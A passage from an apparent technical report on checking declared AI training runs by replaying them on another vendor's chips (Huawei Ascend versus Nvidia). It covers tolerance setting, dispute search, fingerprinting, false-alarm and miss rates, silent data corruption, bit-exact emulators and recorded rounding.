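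Because each GPU runs the whole model during calibration, the difference measured for an operation includes any carried over from earlier operations. A checker could get a tighter tolerance by giving both chips the same recorded inputs for each operation, as Huawei's Accuracy Pre-Check does. This matters more between vendors, where the carried-over difference is probably larger.

The model's owner publishes TAO's tolerances, together with hashes of the weights and the list of operations, before anyone uses the model, so neither side can change the tolerances during a dispute. In a check on training, the owner is the party under suspicion and would benefit from wide tolerances. The checker should therefore repeat the calibration itself or leave it to someone both sides trust.

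### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If the challenger's result differs too much from the provider's, the two search for the operation responsible. The provider splits the model's sequence of operations into a few consecutive groups and commits to each group's inputs and outputs by publishing their hashes. The challenger runs the groups and picks the earliest one whose output differs from the provider's by more than its tolerance. By choosing that group, the challenger accepts everything before it, so the two sides agree on the group's inputs. The provider then splits that group, and they repeat the process until one operation is left.

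With two groups per round, a model with 4,096 operations needs 12 rounds. The four models in the tests took 11 to 13 rounds, and during the search the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computing as it takes to run the model once. With 12 or more groups per round, BERT-large needed about three rounds.

For the last operation, the challenger first applies the calculated bound. If any number in the provider's output is outside it, the provider loses, and nobody has to trust a committee. If every number is inside, a committee repeats the operation on its own machines and votes using the measured tolerances, which are tighter. The vote is reliable only if most of the committee is honest.

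Yao and colleagues suggest extending the search to training by first finding the earliest faulty step, then the faulty operation within it. Splitting a 100-step segment into two groups per round would add about seven rounds. The developer would need the state after each step, or 340 terabytes for the segment at 3.4 terabytes per checkpoint. It could avoid storing these states by rerunning the segment on its own chips if a dispute arises, provided its training is repeatable to the last bit.

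### What TAO leaves open

Yao and colleagues tested only running models, not training them, so they have no measured tolerances for gradients or optimizer steps. They used four Nvidia GPUs, FP32, and software settings that reduce random variation. They expect the method to work on other accelerators if someone calibrates it for each combination of hardware and software. New library versions can also require recalibration. This is likely to happen regularly with CANN, since Huawei warns that updates can change results.

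The calculated bounds have a more basic limitation. They assume IEEE 754 arithmetic, but Khattak and colleagues found that GPU matrix units do not follow that standard. TAO's tests probably avoided the problem because they ran in FP32 with the 19-bit TF32 format turned off. Nvidia's matrix units, called tensor cores, don't multiply FP32 numbers, so the work should have gone to the GPU's ordinary arithmetic circuits. Large training runs, however, rely on the matrix units.

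If a matrix unit's design is known, a checker can work out an error bound for it. The A100's BF16 unit adds eight products to the running sum in each pass. Except with extremely small values, lining up the terms can cut off up to 2⁻²⁴ of the largest term from each of the eight others, and conversion to FP32 can cut off another 2⁻²³ of the result. The loss per pass is therefore at most 10 × 2⁻²⁴ of the total of the absolute values. A sum of 4,096 products takes 512 passes, so the bound is about 0.0003 of that total, close to the 0.00024 for IEEE arithmetic.

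The same calculation for FP8 gives a useless bound. The H100's native FP8 unit adds 32 products per pass and keeps only 13 binary places, so each pass can lose up to 32 × 2⁻¹³ of the total of the absolute values. Over 128 passes, the bound reaches half that total, and a tolerance that large would accept almost anything.

The probabilistic bound doesn't solve the problem, because Nvidia's units cut off the extra bits instead of rounding to nearest, so the errors don't average to zero. Nobody has published enough about the circuit in Huawei's Cube unit to do either calculation, so measurement is the only option there for now.

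Some operations also return a choice instead of a number, such as which sub-network processes a token in a mixture-of-experts model. Yao and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance on a rule for near-ties, such as picking the option that comes first in a list. The original training run would have to use this rule. The rule also needs a limit for what counts as a near-tie, and two chips could disagree about whether a pair of scores right at that limit qualifies. The developer could instead record which sub-network each token went to, and the checker could follow the record and test whether each choice scored close enough to the best one.

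### Setting a tolerance for weights

Jia and colleagues designed the distance test that Shavit later adopted for owners of stolen models, and also for companies that outsource training and want to check the work. The tolerance, which they call δ, has to satisfy

largest distance in an honest replay < δ < d_ref

Here d_ref is the distance between two models with the same architecture and training data but different initial weights and batches. It is also the reference distance in the ResNet results.

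For a short segment, d_ref is far too high an upper limit. Suppose 100 steps of training move the weights by 0.02 × d_ref. A tolerance of 0.05 × d_ref satisfies the condition, but it would also accept a record in which the weights had not moved at all. A better limit is the distance the weights moved during the segment, which is the denominator of the ratio r(k).

Jia and colleagues also suggest setting δ to the average size of a few gradient updates. With one-step segments, a record that skipped the step would often pass, because its error would be exactly one update. With segments of several hundred steps, the same δ would probably be a much smaller part of the total change in the weights.

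One approach is to replay the segments in which the weights moved furthest, partly because a forger's errors should be easier to see there. These segments also have the largest gap between the rounding differences in an honest run and the weight changes from training. But a developer who knows this rule could put a false declaration in a segment where the weights moved less, so it would help to replay some randomly chosen segments too.

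*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) keeps d_ref as the reference distance and states that the checker should calibrate the threshold before verification starts. This protects the developer, since the checker can't lower the threshold after seeing a result it dislikes.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance reduces many weights to one number, so several different checkpoints can fall below the threshold. In a model with a million weights, a distance of 1 could mean that one weight is off by 1, which looks like a fault or a deliberate edit, or that every weight is off by 0.001, which resembles rounding. A checker can tell these cases apart by applying TAO's percentiles to the weights, or by setting a separate tolerance for each layer.

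*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) considers thresholds that change from step to step, depending on the current weights and on settings such as the learning rate. Each threshold has to accept at least a chosen share of honest replays. Varying the threshold makes sense because the learning rate scales the rounding difference that each step adds. If the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak late in the run and the gradient errors stay the same size, each step adds a tenth as much rounding difference, and a tolerance measured at the peak would be about ten times too wide. The checker therefore needs to calibrate on segments from several phases of training, each the same length as the segments in the actual check.

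### Fingerprints instead of checkpoints

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) aim to let researchers prove which data they trained a model on. They record a small fingerprint of the model at every update instead of saving a full checkpoint, and replay about 1% of the updates. They call the fingerprint "behavioral", but it summarises the model's weights, and they compute it without running the model on test texts.

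To make the fingerprint, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix of random numbers and hashes the result. If a weight matrix has 4,096 columns and the fingerprint keeps 1% of that width, the product has 41 columns. To change the weights without changing the product, someone must alter at least 42 numbers in every row they touch, because changes to 41 or fewer cannot cancel out in the multiplication.

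For each update, the system works as follows:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights and of the optimizer state, along with a hash of the training batch.
2. After the update, it records the new fingerprints.
3. It uses the recorded values to generate a random number, which decides whether to replay the update. The trainer can't know the answer before committing to the result.
4. If the update is chosen, the system restores the old state, runs the declared update program again and compares the new weight fingerprint and the full optimizer state with the recorded ones.

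Each record includes a hash of the one before it, so nobody can remove or replace a record without breaking the chain. An outside verifier reads the chain and checks that the final model belongs to it, which takes far less computing than training.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest model, split across two Nvidia H100 GPUs, took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory with the system. They made some smaller comparisons on an A100. In a test with a 100-million-parameter model, the training losses with and without the system were identical to the last bit on the same hardware.

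The replays run on the trainer's own machine, so Liu and Sharma did not test one type of chip checking another, and the verifier must trust the recording software to resist tampering. The software is obfuscated to make tampering harder, but Liu and Sharma did not carry out a full professional security audit. A government checking a rival's training run might not accept that.

In their attack tests, Liu and Sharma treated two fingerprints as equal if their numbers differed by no more than about 0.001%, a limit they chose to suit FP32 precision. Judging by the drift between the H200 runs of Chang and colleagues, this limit might be wide enough for one step on matching chips, but certainly not for a 100-step segment.

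The fingerprints are also hard to use across vendors because the system hashes the product of the two matrices, and a hash changes completely if one bit of its input changes. The hash can show that two sets of weights match, but not that they are close. To allow a check for closeness, the developer would have to record the product itself, or keep it and reveal it on request.

A checker could use the unhashed product to estimate how far apart two sets of weights are. Matrix multiplication is linear, so the difference between two products equals the product computed from the difference in weights. With a random fingerprint of 1% of the width, the distance between two products is typically about a tenth of the distance between the weights, so the checker can multiply it by ten to estimate the drift. For a model with 285 billion parameters at 32 bits each, the record would take about 11 gigabytes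 per step, instead of 1.14 terabytes for the full weights. A checker could follow the drift through a segment step by step and see whether it grows smoothly, as rounding differences should, or jumps. It would still need full checkpoints to start each replay.

### Comparing behaviour

To compare behaviour, a checker runs the recorded checkpoint and its own replayed one on the same texts and compares the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p and q are the two models' probabilities for a token. It is zero if the models assign the same probabilities. If one model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the divergence is 0.0002.

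Liu and Sharma use this measure to test whether a change that the fingerprint doesn't detect can still alter a model. When they made structured changes to a 100-million-parameter model, the undetected ones didn't change its top predictions. Their system can also record the highest-scoring predictions for each training input, which would let a checker compare behaviour during the run as well as at the end.

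The checker can calibrate a behavioural tolerance the same way as one for weights. It runs three checkpoints on one chip: the developer's from the start of the segment, the developer's from the end, and its own replayed version of the end. The two end checkpoints should diverge much less from each other than from the start checkpoint.

A tolerance works best for short segments of training. Chang and colleagues reran complete training runs with the same seed, and a tolerance wide enough to accept those reruns would also accept many models trained from other seeds. Passing such a check therefore couldn't confirm that the developer had carried out the particular run it declared.

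## How often would the check accuse an honest developer or miss a false declaration?

A replay with a tolerance is a statistical test. It raises a false alarm when it rejects an honest segment, for instance because the two chips differed more than they did during calibration. It misses a false declaration when the falsehood moved the weights by less than the tolerance. A wider tolerance causes fewer false alarms but more misses.

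Both rates describe a single replay, but the verdict on a training run may depend on hundreds of replays.

### From one replay to a whole run

Suppose a share p of the segments is false, and the checker replays n segments chosen at random. Each replay of a false segment detects it with probability d. The chance of catching the developer at least once is

P(catch) = 1 − (1 − p·d)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments are false and the checker replays 300 with perfect detection (d = 1), the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The same reasoning applies to an honest developer. If each replay raises a false alarm with probability α, the chance of at least one is

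P(accuse) = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per segment, 300 replays would accuse an honest developer about 26% of the time.

If detection is imperfect, the checker needs more replays, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. The table assumes that 1% of a dishonest developer's segments are false and that α is 0.1%.

| Chance of detecting a false segment | Chance that 300 replays catch the developer | Replays needed for a 95% chance | Chance that this many replays accuse an honest developer |
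|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 | 26% |
| 50% | 78% | 598 | 45% |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 | 95% |

In the last row, false segments trigger alarms as often as ordinary rounding does, so an alarm tells the checker very little.

The length of a run hardly affects these figures if the run has far more segments than the checker replays. Cankaya makes the same point about inference, where checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching a party that misreports 0.1% of its records. Cankaya's method requires an exact bitwise match on Nvidia GPUs, so an honest record should never fail. If the check instead allowed a tolerance and had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per record, checking 3,200 records would lead to a false accusation against an honest party 96% of the time.

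In shorter runs, the checker may have to repeat much of the training. A run of 70,000 steps has only 700 segments of 100 steps, so 300 replays would repeat 43% of it. If seven segments were false, the checker would have a 98% chance of catching at least one. This is slightly higher than the formula predicts because the checker never picks the same segment twice.

Sampling is unlikely to find a single false segment unless it covers most of the run. *ReplayAudit* calculates that a checker would have to sample 180 of 200 steps for a 90% chance of picking the one false step. Replaying the next segment would not reveal the false one, because that replay starts from the developer's recorded weights. If the developer secretly used other data in segment 40, a correctly declared segment 41 would still pass.

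### How a wider tolerance changes the verdict

Suppose the distance between an honest replay's result and the record follows a bell curve with an average of 1, in some unit, and a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that a certain kind of false declaration raises the average to 1.8 with the same spread. These invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between accusing honest developers and missing false declarations. The last two columns assume 300 replays, with false declarations for 1% of the dishonest developer's segments.

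| Tolerance | False alarms per honest replay | Misses per false segment | Honest developer accused | Dishonest developer caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 1.6 | 0.13% | 16% | 33% | 92% |
| 1.8 | 0.003% | 50% | 1% | 78% |
| 2.0 | 0.00003% | 84% | 0.01% | 38% |

A tolerance of 1.4 makes a single replay equally unlikely to reject an honest segment or pass a false one, but it would reject almost every honest run. A tolerance of 1.8 works much better, even though it misses half the false segments. With 600 replays instead of 300, it would catch the dishonest developer 95% of the time and accuse an honest one 2% of the time. Extra replays can therefore make up for a fairly wide tolerance, as long as some false segments still exceed it.

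Real differences between chips probably include more outliers than a bell curve would have. In the AMD–Nvidia training test by Rhyner and colleagues, the largest loss gap on web text was about 18 times the median. If the gaps had followed a bell curve centred on zero, the largest of 200 would have been about four times the median. A checker who measures only the typical difference and assumes a bell curve would set the tolerance too low.

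A checker would also struggle to prove that false alarms are rare enough. To keep the chance of accusing an honest developer at 1% over 300 replays, the false-alarm rate per replay, α, must be about 1 in 30,000. If N honest replays produce no alarm, the checker can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/N, so it would need about 90,000 honest replays without an alarm. At 100 steps each, those replays would take as much computing as nearly 130 training runs of 70,000 steps. The checker would have to calibrate on smaller models or add a safety margin instead, and neither gives the same assurance.

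### Replaying a flagged segment again

Some false alarms are due to chance, for example when the checker's GPU adds numbers in a random order. If the checker rejects a segment only when two independent replays fail, α drops from 0.1% to 0.0001%, and a check with 300 initial replays would accuse an honest developer only 0.03% of the time. Requiring two failures also lowers the detection rate. If one replay detects 90% of false segments, both replays detect 81%, and the chance of catching the developer in the earlier example falls from 93% to 91%.

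A second replay helps much less when the chips come from different vendors, because most differences between their results are repeatable. If nine in ten false alarms come from repeatable differences, replaying again on the same chip lowers the chance of accusing an honest developer only from 26% to 24%. The checker would learn more by changing the conditions, such as the type of chip, or by searching for the operation that caused the difference.

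The checker could also reject a run only if at least two segments fail. With 300 replays and the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, the chance of accusing an honest developer falls from 26% to 4%. But the chance of catching a developer with 1% false segments also falls, from 95% to 80%, even if the check detects every false segment it replays. A developer with only one false segment would pass unless a false alarm occurred on another segment.

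These calculations assume that false alarms occur independently, but a software update in the middle of a run could shift every later segment outside the tolerance. Yao and colleagues expect new devices, kernels or libraries to cause disputes of this kind in TAO. They suggest approving a list of configurations in advance and updating the tolerances when honest drift appears. A second replay would raise the same alarms, so the checker should see whether they begin at a recorded update before accusing anyone.

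### Error rates in TAO

Yao and colleagues measured both kinds of error for models running on Nvidia GPUs. With tolerances set from measured differences between GPUs, 1,000 honest inputs caused no disputes. By the 3/N rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% per input. At that rate, an honest provider would have a 59% chance of being accused at least once in 300 checks.

The test for misses simulated a dishonest provider that knew the model, the input and the tolerances. The provider could add small errors to the results of individual operations, and it succeeded if the model switched to a chosen wrong prediction while every error stayed within its tolerance. The table shows how often this worked. The ranges cover target predictions that were initially anywhere from likely to very unlikely under the model.

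| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, at one, two and three times the measured limits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Calculated, worst case | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |

With measured tolerances, none of the 1,250 attempted attacks on each model succeeded, but a better method of attack might.

In failed attempts on Qwen3-8B, errors within the measured limits closed, on average, at most about 4% of the gap between the original prediction and the target. Doubling the limits raised this to 8%, and tripling them raised it to 11%. Under the probabilistic bounds, failed attempts closed up to 40% of the gap, and a few others succeeded. If the percentage kept growing linearly with the limits, limits about 11 times the measured ones would let an attacker get as close to the target as the probabilistic bounds do. This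 extrapolation is rough, but it matters because a check between Ascend and Nvidia chips might need a tolerance that wide.

The tests covered single predictions from a finished model. A developer that misstates its training has a different aim and thousands of steps to work with, so these figures can't be used as miss rates for a training replay.

TAO also uses the error rates to set penalties. Cheating must cost more on average than it saves, so the penalty has to exceed

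saving / (chance of catching a cheat − chance of penalising an honest provider)

If the system checks 5% of tasks and misses 0.1% of cheats, it catches a cheat 4.995% of the time. If it also wrongly penalises 0.1% of honest providers, honesty pays better only when the penalty is more than about 20 times what a provider saves by cheating. If it wrongly penalises 4%, the penalty must be about 100 times the saving. If it penalised honest providers as often as it caught cheats, no penalty would make honesty pay better.

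### ReplayAudit's exact comparison

*ReplayAudit* avoids the trade-off by replaying on matching chips and software, which lets it require identical bits. All 29 audits on A100 GPUs of one honest run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model passed. In a simulation, none of 15,000 clean audits raised a false alarm, but the simulation tests the system's logic more than the behaviour of chips. Exact replay also made training slower. Recording a 7-billion-parameter model with deterministic kernels took 13–50% longer, depending on the length of the texts.

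The system's sampling design would also work with a tolerance. Once the developer has committed to its records, the system ranks the steps by how unusual their reported loss changes and update sizes are. It draws 80% of the sample from the most unusual 15% of steps and the rest from the other 85%.

This worked well for some false declarations. In 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers multiplied the learning rate by four at five steps. Three of the five were always in the unusual group, so ten samples had a 64% chance of including at least one altered step, compared with 23% for random sampling. Skipped updates were harder to detect. In two of three runs, none of the five skipped steps were in the unusual group, and the chance of sampling at least one fell to 5%.

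A developer can also report smooth numbers to hide unusual steps. For a 90% chance of picking a false step, the checker would then need 92 samples, compared with 74 for random sampling. Those 18 extra samples are a small burden if the ranking often helps. But a checker using a tolerance would also have to calibrate it on unusual steps, since two chips may differ more on them even when the developer is honest.

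In a full test, the researchers planted two false reports and one skipped update in a 100-step run. The system drew ten steps to check and rejected the run at the eighth, where the developer had reported an update of size zero and the replay gave 0.085. A check with a tolerance would probably have caught this too, because skipping a whole update is a large change.

### Honest outliers

A hardware fault can make an honest developer's record wrong. In silent data corruption, a fault produces a wrong result without any error signal. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that faults in unprotected circuits can cause this even in GPUs with strong error protection. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the developers of Google's Gemini models estimated that silent data corruption could affect training every one to two weeks at their scale.

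At that rate, a 90-day run would have about 6 to 13 events. If the run had 700 segments, about 1% to 2% of them would contain an event, which is close to the share of false segments in the earlier examples. If only one event in ten moved the weights beyond the tolerance, faults alone would produce a false-alarm rate of 0.1–0.2% per segment. Ascend chips may have a different fault rate.

Many hardware faults would probably cause errors small enough to stay within the check's tolerance. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud platform had removed from service. Most errors in individual computations and gradients were relatively small, but some runs ended with different weights or had spikes in the loss. *TrainSDC* adds that an error's initial size is a poor guide to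 its harm, because some errors fade and others bias later updates. A fault early in a segment could therefore look harmless in the developer's logs and still cause the replay to fail.

A developer can remove some faults during training. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) looked for suspicious updates in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters and recomputed the latest step whenever they found one, which limited the damage. They warn that corruption can look like ordinary numerical noise, so this kind of detection won't find every fault.

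A second replay on a different machine shows whether the fault occurred on the checker's first machine. It can't clear an honest developer if the fault occurred during the original run, because the record contains the wrong result and every correct replay will disagree with it. The developer can't clear itself by rerunning the segment either, since a false record would produce the same disagreement.

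The location of the error may help distinguish a hardware fault from a false declaration. A fault in one chip would probably start in one part of one operation, while undeclared training data would change gradients throughout the model. The developer could also show maintenance records for the faulty machine. Both sides should agree in advance on what evidence counts and how many segments a developer may blame on hardware, or a dishonest developer could explain away every failure. *ReplayAudit* treats crashes and other failures of the checker's own software as inconclusive, a sensible rule for any replay.

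### What can fit inside a tolerance

More replays can't catch a false declaration whose effect always stays below the tolerance. Under the simple update rule, training one step with a learning rate 1% higher than declared moves the weights 1% further. A tolerance of 2% of the recorded movement would accept this, but a tolerance of 0.5% would reject it. Replacing a single text in a batch of thousands would usually change the step by less than 1%. The miss rate therefore depends on the size of the falsehood.

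Cankaya lists other things that approximate matching can miss when a party runs a model, including unreported software changes, extra computation alongside the declared work, and messages hidden in the outputs. Statistical checks can limit how much a party hides in these ways but can't rule out hiding altogether. For training, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* found that the original proof-of-learning test could accept false records.

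According to Badash and colleagues, Ong and colleagues (2025) treat the differences between chips as "small enough" to ignore in typical AI work. The TAO researchers similarly assume that neural networks tolerate small rounding differences and that users rarely notice them. Badash and colleagues accept that this may hold in many practical cases, but they object that nobody has guaranteed it for unusual cases or against a party that deliberately exploits the differences.

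TAO's attack tests address part of this objection, since the tolerances measured on Nvidia GPUs were too small for the tested attacker to exploit. The objection is stronger for training across vendors, because differences grow from step to step, the tolerance has to be wider, and a developer could exploit it in every segment.

The checker could measure its miss rate by recording honest training segments on Ascend chips, pairing them with false declarations, and counting how many a replay on Nvidia GPUs catches at each tolerance. Each declaration would contain an error of known size, such as a wrong learning rate or a changed share of the data. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

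## Can the checker reproduce the other chip's exact bits instead?

A checker needs no tolerance if its replay matches the developer's result in every bit. Any difference is then evidence against the record, and a dishonest developer has no margin to hide a change in. Researchers have tried three ways to get an exact match. The checker can imitate the developer's chip in software, the developer can record how its chip rounded, or both can use arithmetic that gives the same bits on every chip. Imitation also works for finished runs if the developer kept good records. The other two approaches change how the developer trains. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of them on an Ascend chip.

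### Imitating an Nvidia matrix unit

Hawkeye, the emulator that Badash and colleagues built, runs on a CPU (an ordinary processor) and returns the numbers that an Nvidia matrix unit would have returned. To learn how the unit works, they wrote small CUDA programs that issue one matrix instruction at a time, on tiles of 16 × 16 numbers, and put it through a sequence of tests:

1. Multiply 2047 by 2047, which gives one of the longest products two FP16 numbers can have, and confirm that the unit keeps all of it.
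2. Find which terms the unit adds together before the others join in.
3. Find how many places the unit keeps.
4. Use terms just above and just below a halfway point to see whether the unit rounds the bits it shifts out or cuts them off.
5. Check whether the unit adjusts products before adding them, including products of subnormal numbers.
6. Check how the unit rounds the final total.

The second test, which takes the most work, relies on huge values that cancel out and tiny ones that the unit drops if they arrive too early. Xie and colleagues used the same approach to find the order of addition. Badash and colleagues gave the huge values to every possible group of terms in turn and noted which groups cancelled without losing any tiny term. On Ampere, the only group of more than one term that passed was the running sum together with the first eight products.

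The finished emulator matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random tile multiplications. Badash and colleagues also claim a 100% success rate on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, though they describe only the tile tests in detail. They leave whole models to future work.

### Imitating the rest of the forward pass

A correct model of the matrix unit isn't enough to reproduce another chip's exact bits, as a test by Cankaya shows. Cankaya ran the same prompt through Qwen 2.5 7B in FP16 on seven Nvidia products. The H100 and the H200, which share a matrix unit, gave identical hidden states. The A100 and the L40S did not, although Khattak and Mikaitis found that the two chips' FP16 units behave identically. The distance between the A100's and the L40S's hidden states was 0.45, compared with 0.53 between the A100's and the H100's. Something other than the matrix unit must explain the difference between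 the A100 and the L40S, most likely the choice of kernel.

Cankaya's emulator therefore models the software as well. It covers Qwen 3 4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters and 36 layers, and runs entirely on a CPU. Besides the matrix units, Cankaya reproduced the software effects described earlier, such as the order of long sums, merged instructions and rounding to BF16 between kernels. The emulator also needed:

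- the answers that the GPU's built-in exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots give, which Cankaya collected by running the possible inputs on a real chip (the table for one exponential function takes 4 GB);
- the sines and cosines that encode each token's position, which come out slightly differently in Nvidia's maths library and in a CPU's;
- a catalogue of the kernel that cuBLAS chooses for each matrix shape, which Cankaya built once per chip.

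In an attention layer with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those from an A100. The feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately after attention, matched on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. Cankaya also ran the complete forward pass, from the first layer to the output scores, and the results matched those from an A100.

The catalogue made a large difference. When the emulator instead followed the standard order of CUTLASS, Nvidia's open template library, 37.6% of the numbers in one projection differed from cuBLAS's on an L40 with 8,000 tokens, usually in the last bit or two. The one remaining gap on the H100 is with very short texts, for which cuBLAS sometimes uses a closed kernel that the emulator lacks. At 100 tokens, 37.9% of one projection's outputs were wrong.

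The developer has to change very little. It must avoid kernels that add numbers in a random order and record the exact weights and the conditions that Cankaya held fixed to get matching bits, such as the software versions and the batch size at each step. In return, the checker can catch changes that would pass a tolerance check. When an H100 replayed an A100's results, an undeclared change of attention kernel produced 10.5 times the ordinary difference between the two chips. A different batch size produced 1.08 times that difference, and a different number of GPUs sharing each matrix produced 0.90 times, so neither stood out. An emulator that matches every bit can expose either change whenever it alters the result.

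The emulator can't yet replay a training step because it has no backward pass, no optimizer and no sums across chips. It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models either, although Cankaya inspected the code of one and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacks.

Work published in September 2026 should make the software half easier. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked out the order of addition in cuBLAS by running experiments on it. They wrote short descriptions of what determines a matrix kernel's result, including where the kernel splits a long sum and how many products each instruction adds. The descriptions omit settings that affect only speed, such as how early the kernel loads its data. From these descriptions they built open kernels that matched cuBLAS in every bit on the GB300, GB200 and H100 in FP16, BF16 and FP8, except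 where cuBLAS had a bug. With realistic language-model shapes, the new kernels were at least as fast as those from PyTorch's compiler.

These kernels still need the right Nvidia chip. Yang and colleagues treat each matrix instruction as an exact sum that the chip rounds once, which is simpler than what Khattak and colleagues found in the hardware. This probably doesn't affect their tests, because both kernels run on the same matrix unit and lose the same bits. Yang and colleagues also built programs that decide whether two compiled kernels will always agree, one for Nvidia's instruction set and one for AMD's. A checker could use these to test, without running the kernels, whether a library update changed the arithmetic.

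### How long an emulated segment would take

Hawkeye took between 40.6 and 52.5 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. The slower time works out to about 2.6 billion operations per second, while an H100 can in principle do about a million billion. Badash and colleagues argue that a checker can tolerate a slow emulator because it needs to repeat a calculation only once. They also suggest that emulating in integer arithmetic on a GPU would be faster.

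Cankaya gives no measured speed for the other emulator, only an estimate that emulation needs at least ten times as much computing as ordinary arithmetic. On a 192-core server processor, that would leave about 1.6 trillion operations per second, or 600 times Hawkeye's speed. The server processor's larger size compared with an M4 Pro probably explains only part of the gap, so the estimate looks optimistic until someone writes an emulator that fast.

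The table applies both speeds to training. It assumes 4.7 million tokens per step and six operations per token for every parameter in use, two in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass.

| Replay | One M4 Pro at Hawkeye's speed | One server processor at Cankaya's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step, 1 billion parameters | 4 months | 5 hours |
| 100 steps, 1 billion parameters | 34 years | 20 days |
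| 100 steps, 100 billion parameters in use | 3,400 years | 5.5 years |

A checker can divide this work among many processors, but even at the higher speed, replaying 300 segments of the larger model would occupy about 1,700 server processors for a year. Cankaya's own proposal needs much less computation because it concerns inference, where checking 3,200 sampled texts a day would take about 30 such processors. A training segment is one long chain of steps, and the checker can't sample a small part of a step without knowing the exact inputs to that part.

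The emulator is more practical for settling disagreements. The checker could replay the segment on its own GPUs with a tolerance and use TAO's search to narrow a disagreement to one operation. The emulator would then repeat only that operation, using inputs that both sides accept. At Hawkeye's speed, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix multiplication takes less than a minute, and the exact result would replace the committee vote that TAO uses to settle close cases.

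### What an Ascend emulator would need

Somebody would have to rebuild each part of the emulator for Huawei's chips. The work would probably go as follows:

1. Run tests like Hawkeye's on the Cube unit. Badash and colleagues expect their tests to suit other makers' 16 × 16 matrix units, with some differences between vendors.
2. Run the possible inputs through the chip's exponential, reciprocal and square-root functions and store the answers.
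3. Reconstruct the CANN kernels. Fused kernels such as npu_fusion_attention would be the hardest, and each has a backward version too.
4. List which kernel Huawei's library chooses for each matrix shape, for every version of CANN that the developer used.
5. Work out the order in which HCCL adds numbers from different chips.

The checker would need only a few Ascend chips of the right model for this, and none once it had the emulator, which helps because Huawei exports so few. Huawei, or a developer that writes its own kernels, could save the checker much of the third step by sharing kernel source code. Until someone finishes all five steps, a single unknown rounding could make the comparison fail, because every bit has to match.

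### Recording which way the developer rounded

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), which predates these emulators, describes a way around the chips' differences that doesn't require knowing how the chips work. The developer calculates each layer in FP64, a 64-bit format, and rounds the result to FP32. Two chips may disagree in the last digits of the FP64 result, but rounding usually removes the difference.

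Rounding fails to make the two results match when they fall on either side of a halfway point. Suppose both sides round to two decimal places. The developer's chip gets 0.12499, which rounds to 0.12, but the checker's chip gets 0.12501, which rounds to 0.13. The developer therefore records "down" for this number, and the checker follows the record and uses 0.12.

The checker must not follow such a record for every number. If the developer gets 0.12001 and the checker gets 0.11999, both round to 0.12, but the developer rounds down and the checker rounds up. A checker that copied "down" would end at 0.11. The developer therefore marks a number as "ignore" if it lies within a set threshold of the nearest storable value. The method works as long as the chips' results differ by less than this threshold allows.

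Srivastava and colleagues tested every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs, the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The checker's weights matched the developer's exactly in every test. Rounding without the records did not produce exact matches. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

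The records are large because the developer can't know which entries the checker will need. With five entries packed into each byte, they took 105 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 22 MB for GPT-2. Ordinary file compression reduced these to 91–96 MB and 18–20 MB. The checker used very few of the entries, making about 25 corrections per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2. With coarser rounding, the chips agreed without any corrections, but training was slower.

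Each GPT-2 step used only 512 tokens, so the records came to about 43 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run with 4.7 million tokens per step would need about 200 gigabytes of records per step and 14 petabytes over 70,000 steps, and a larger model would produce more. The slowness of FP64 is also an obstacle for a large model. Hawkeye, a later paper that Srivastava and Boneh worked on, cites the storage required as the drawback of the rounding method.

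The records also give the developer a little freedom. If it knows which chip the checker will use, it can find the numbers that the two chips will round differently and choose either direction for each. With 21 such numbers in a step, it could choose among about two million versions of the updated weights. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a weak attack because every version still comes from the declared data and settings. They also found that differences between chips changed the model much less than a different data order did. The checker should refuse a recorded direction if its own value is nowhere near a halfway point. Otherwise, false entries could change numbers whose rounding was clear.

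### One set of rules for every chip

Developers can also train with operations that return the same bits on any chip. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, trained a language model this way at Gensyn, a company that wants to pool computing power from owners who don't trust each other. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and learned from 400 billion tokens on 48 Nvidia H100s. Gensyn's library, RepOps, runs on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors, and it removes each source of disagreement with a fixed rule:

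- Every sum follows the same order on every chip.
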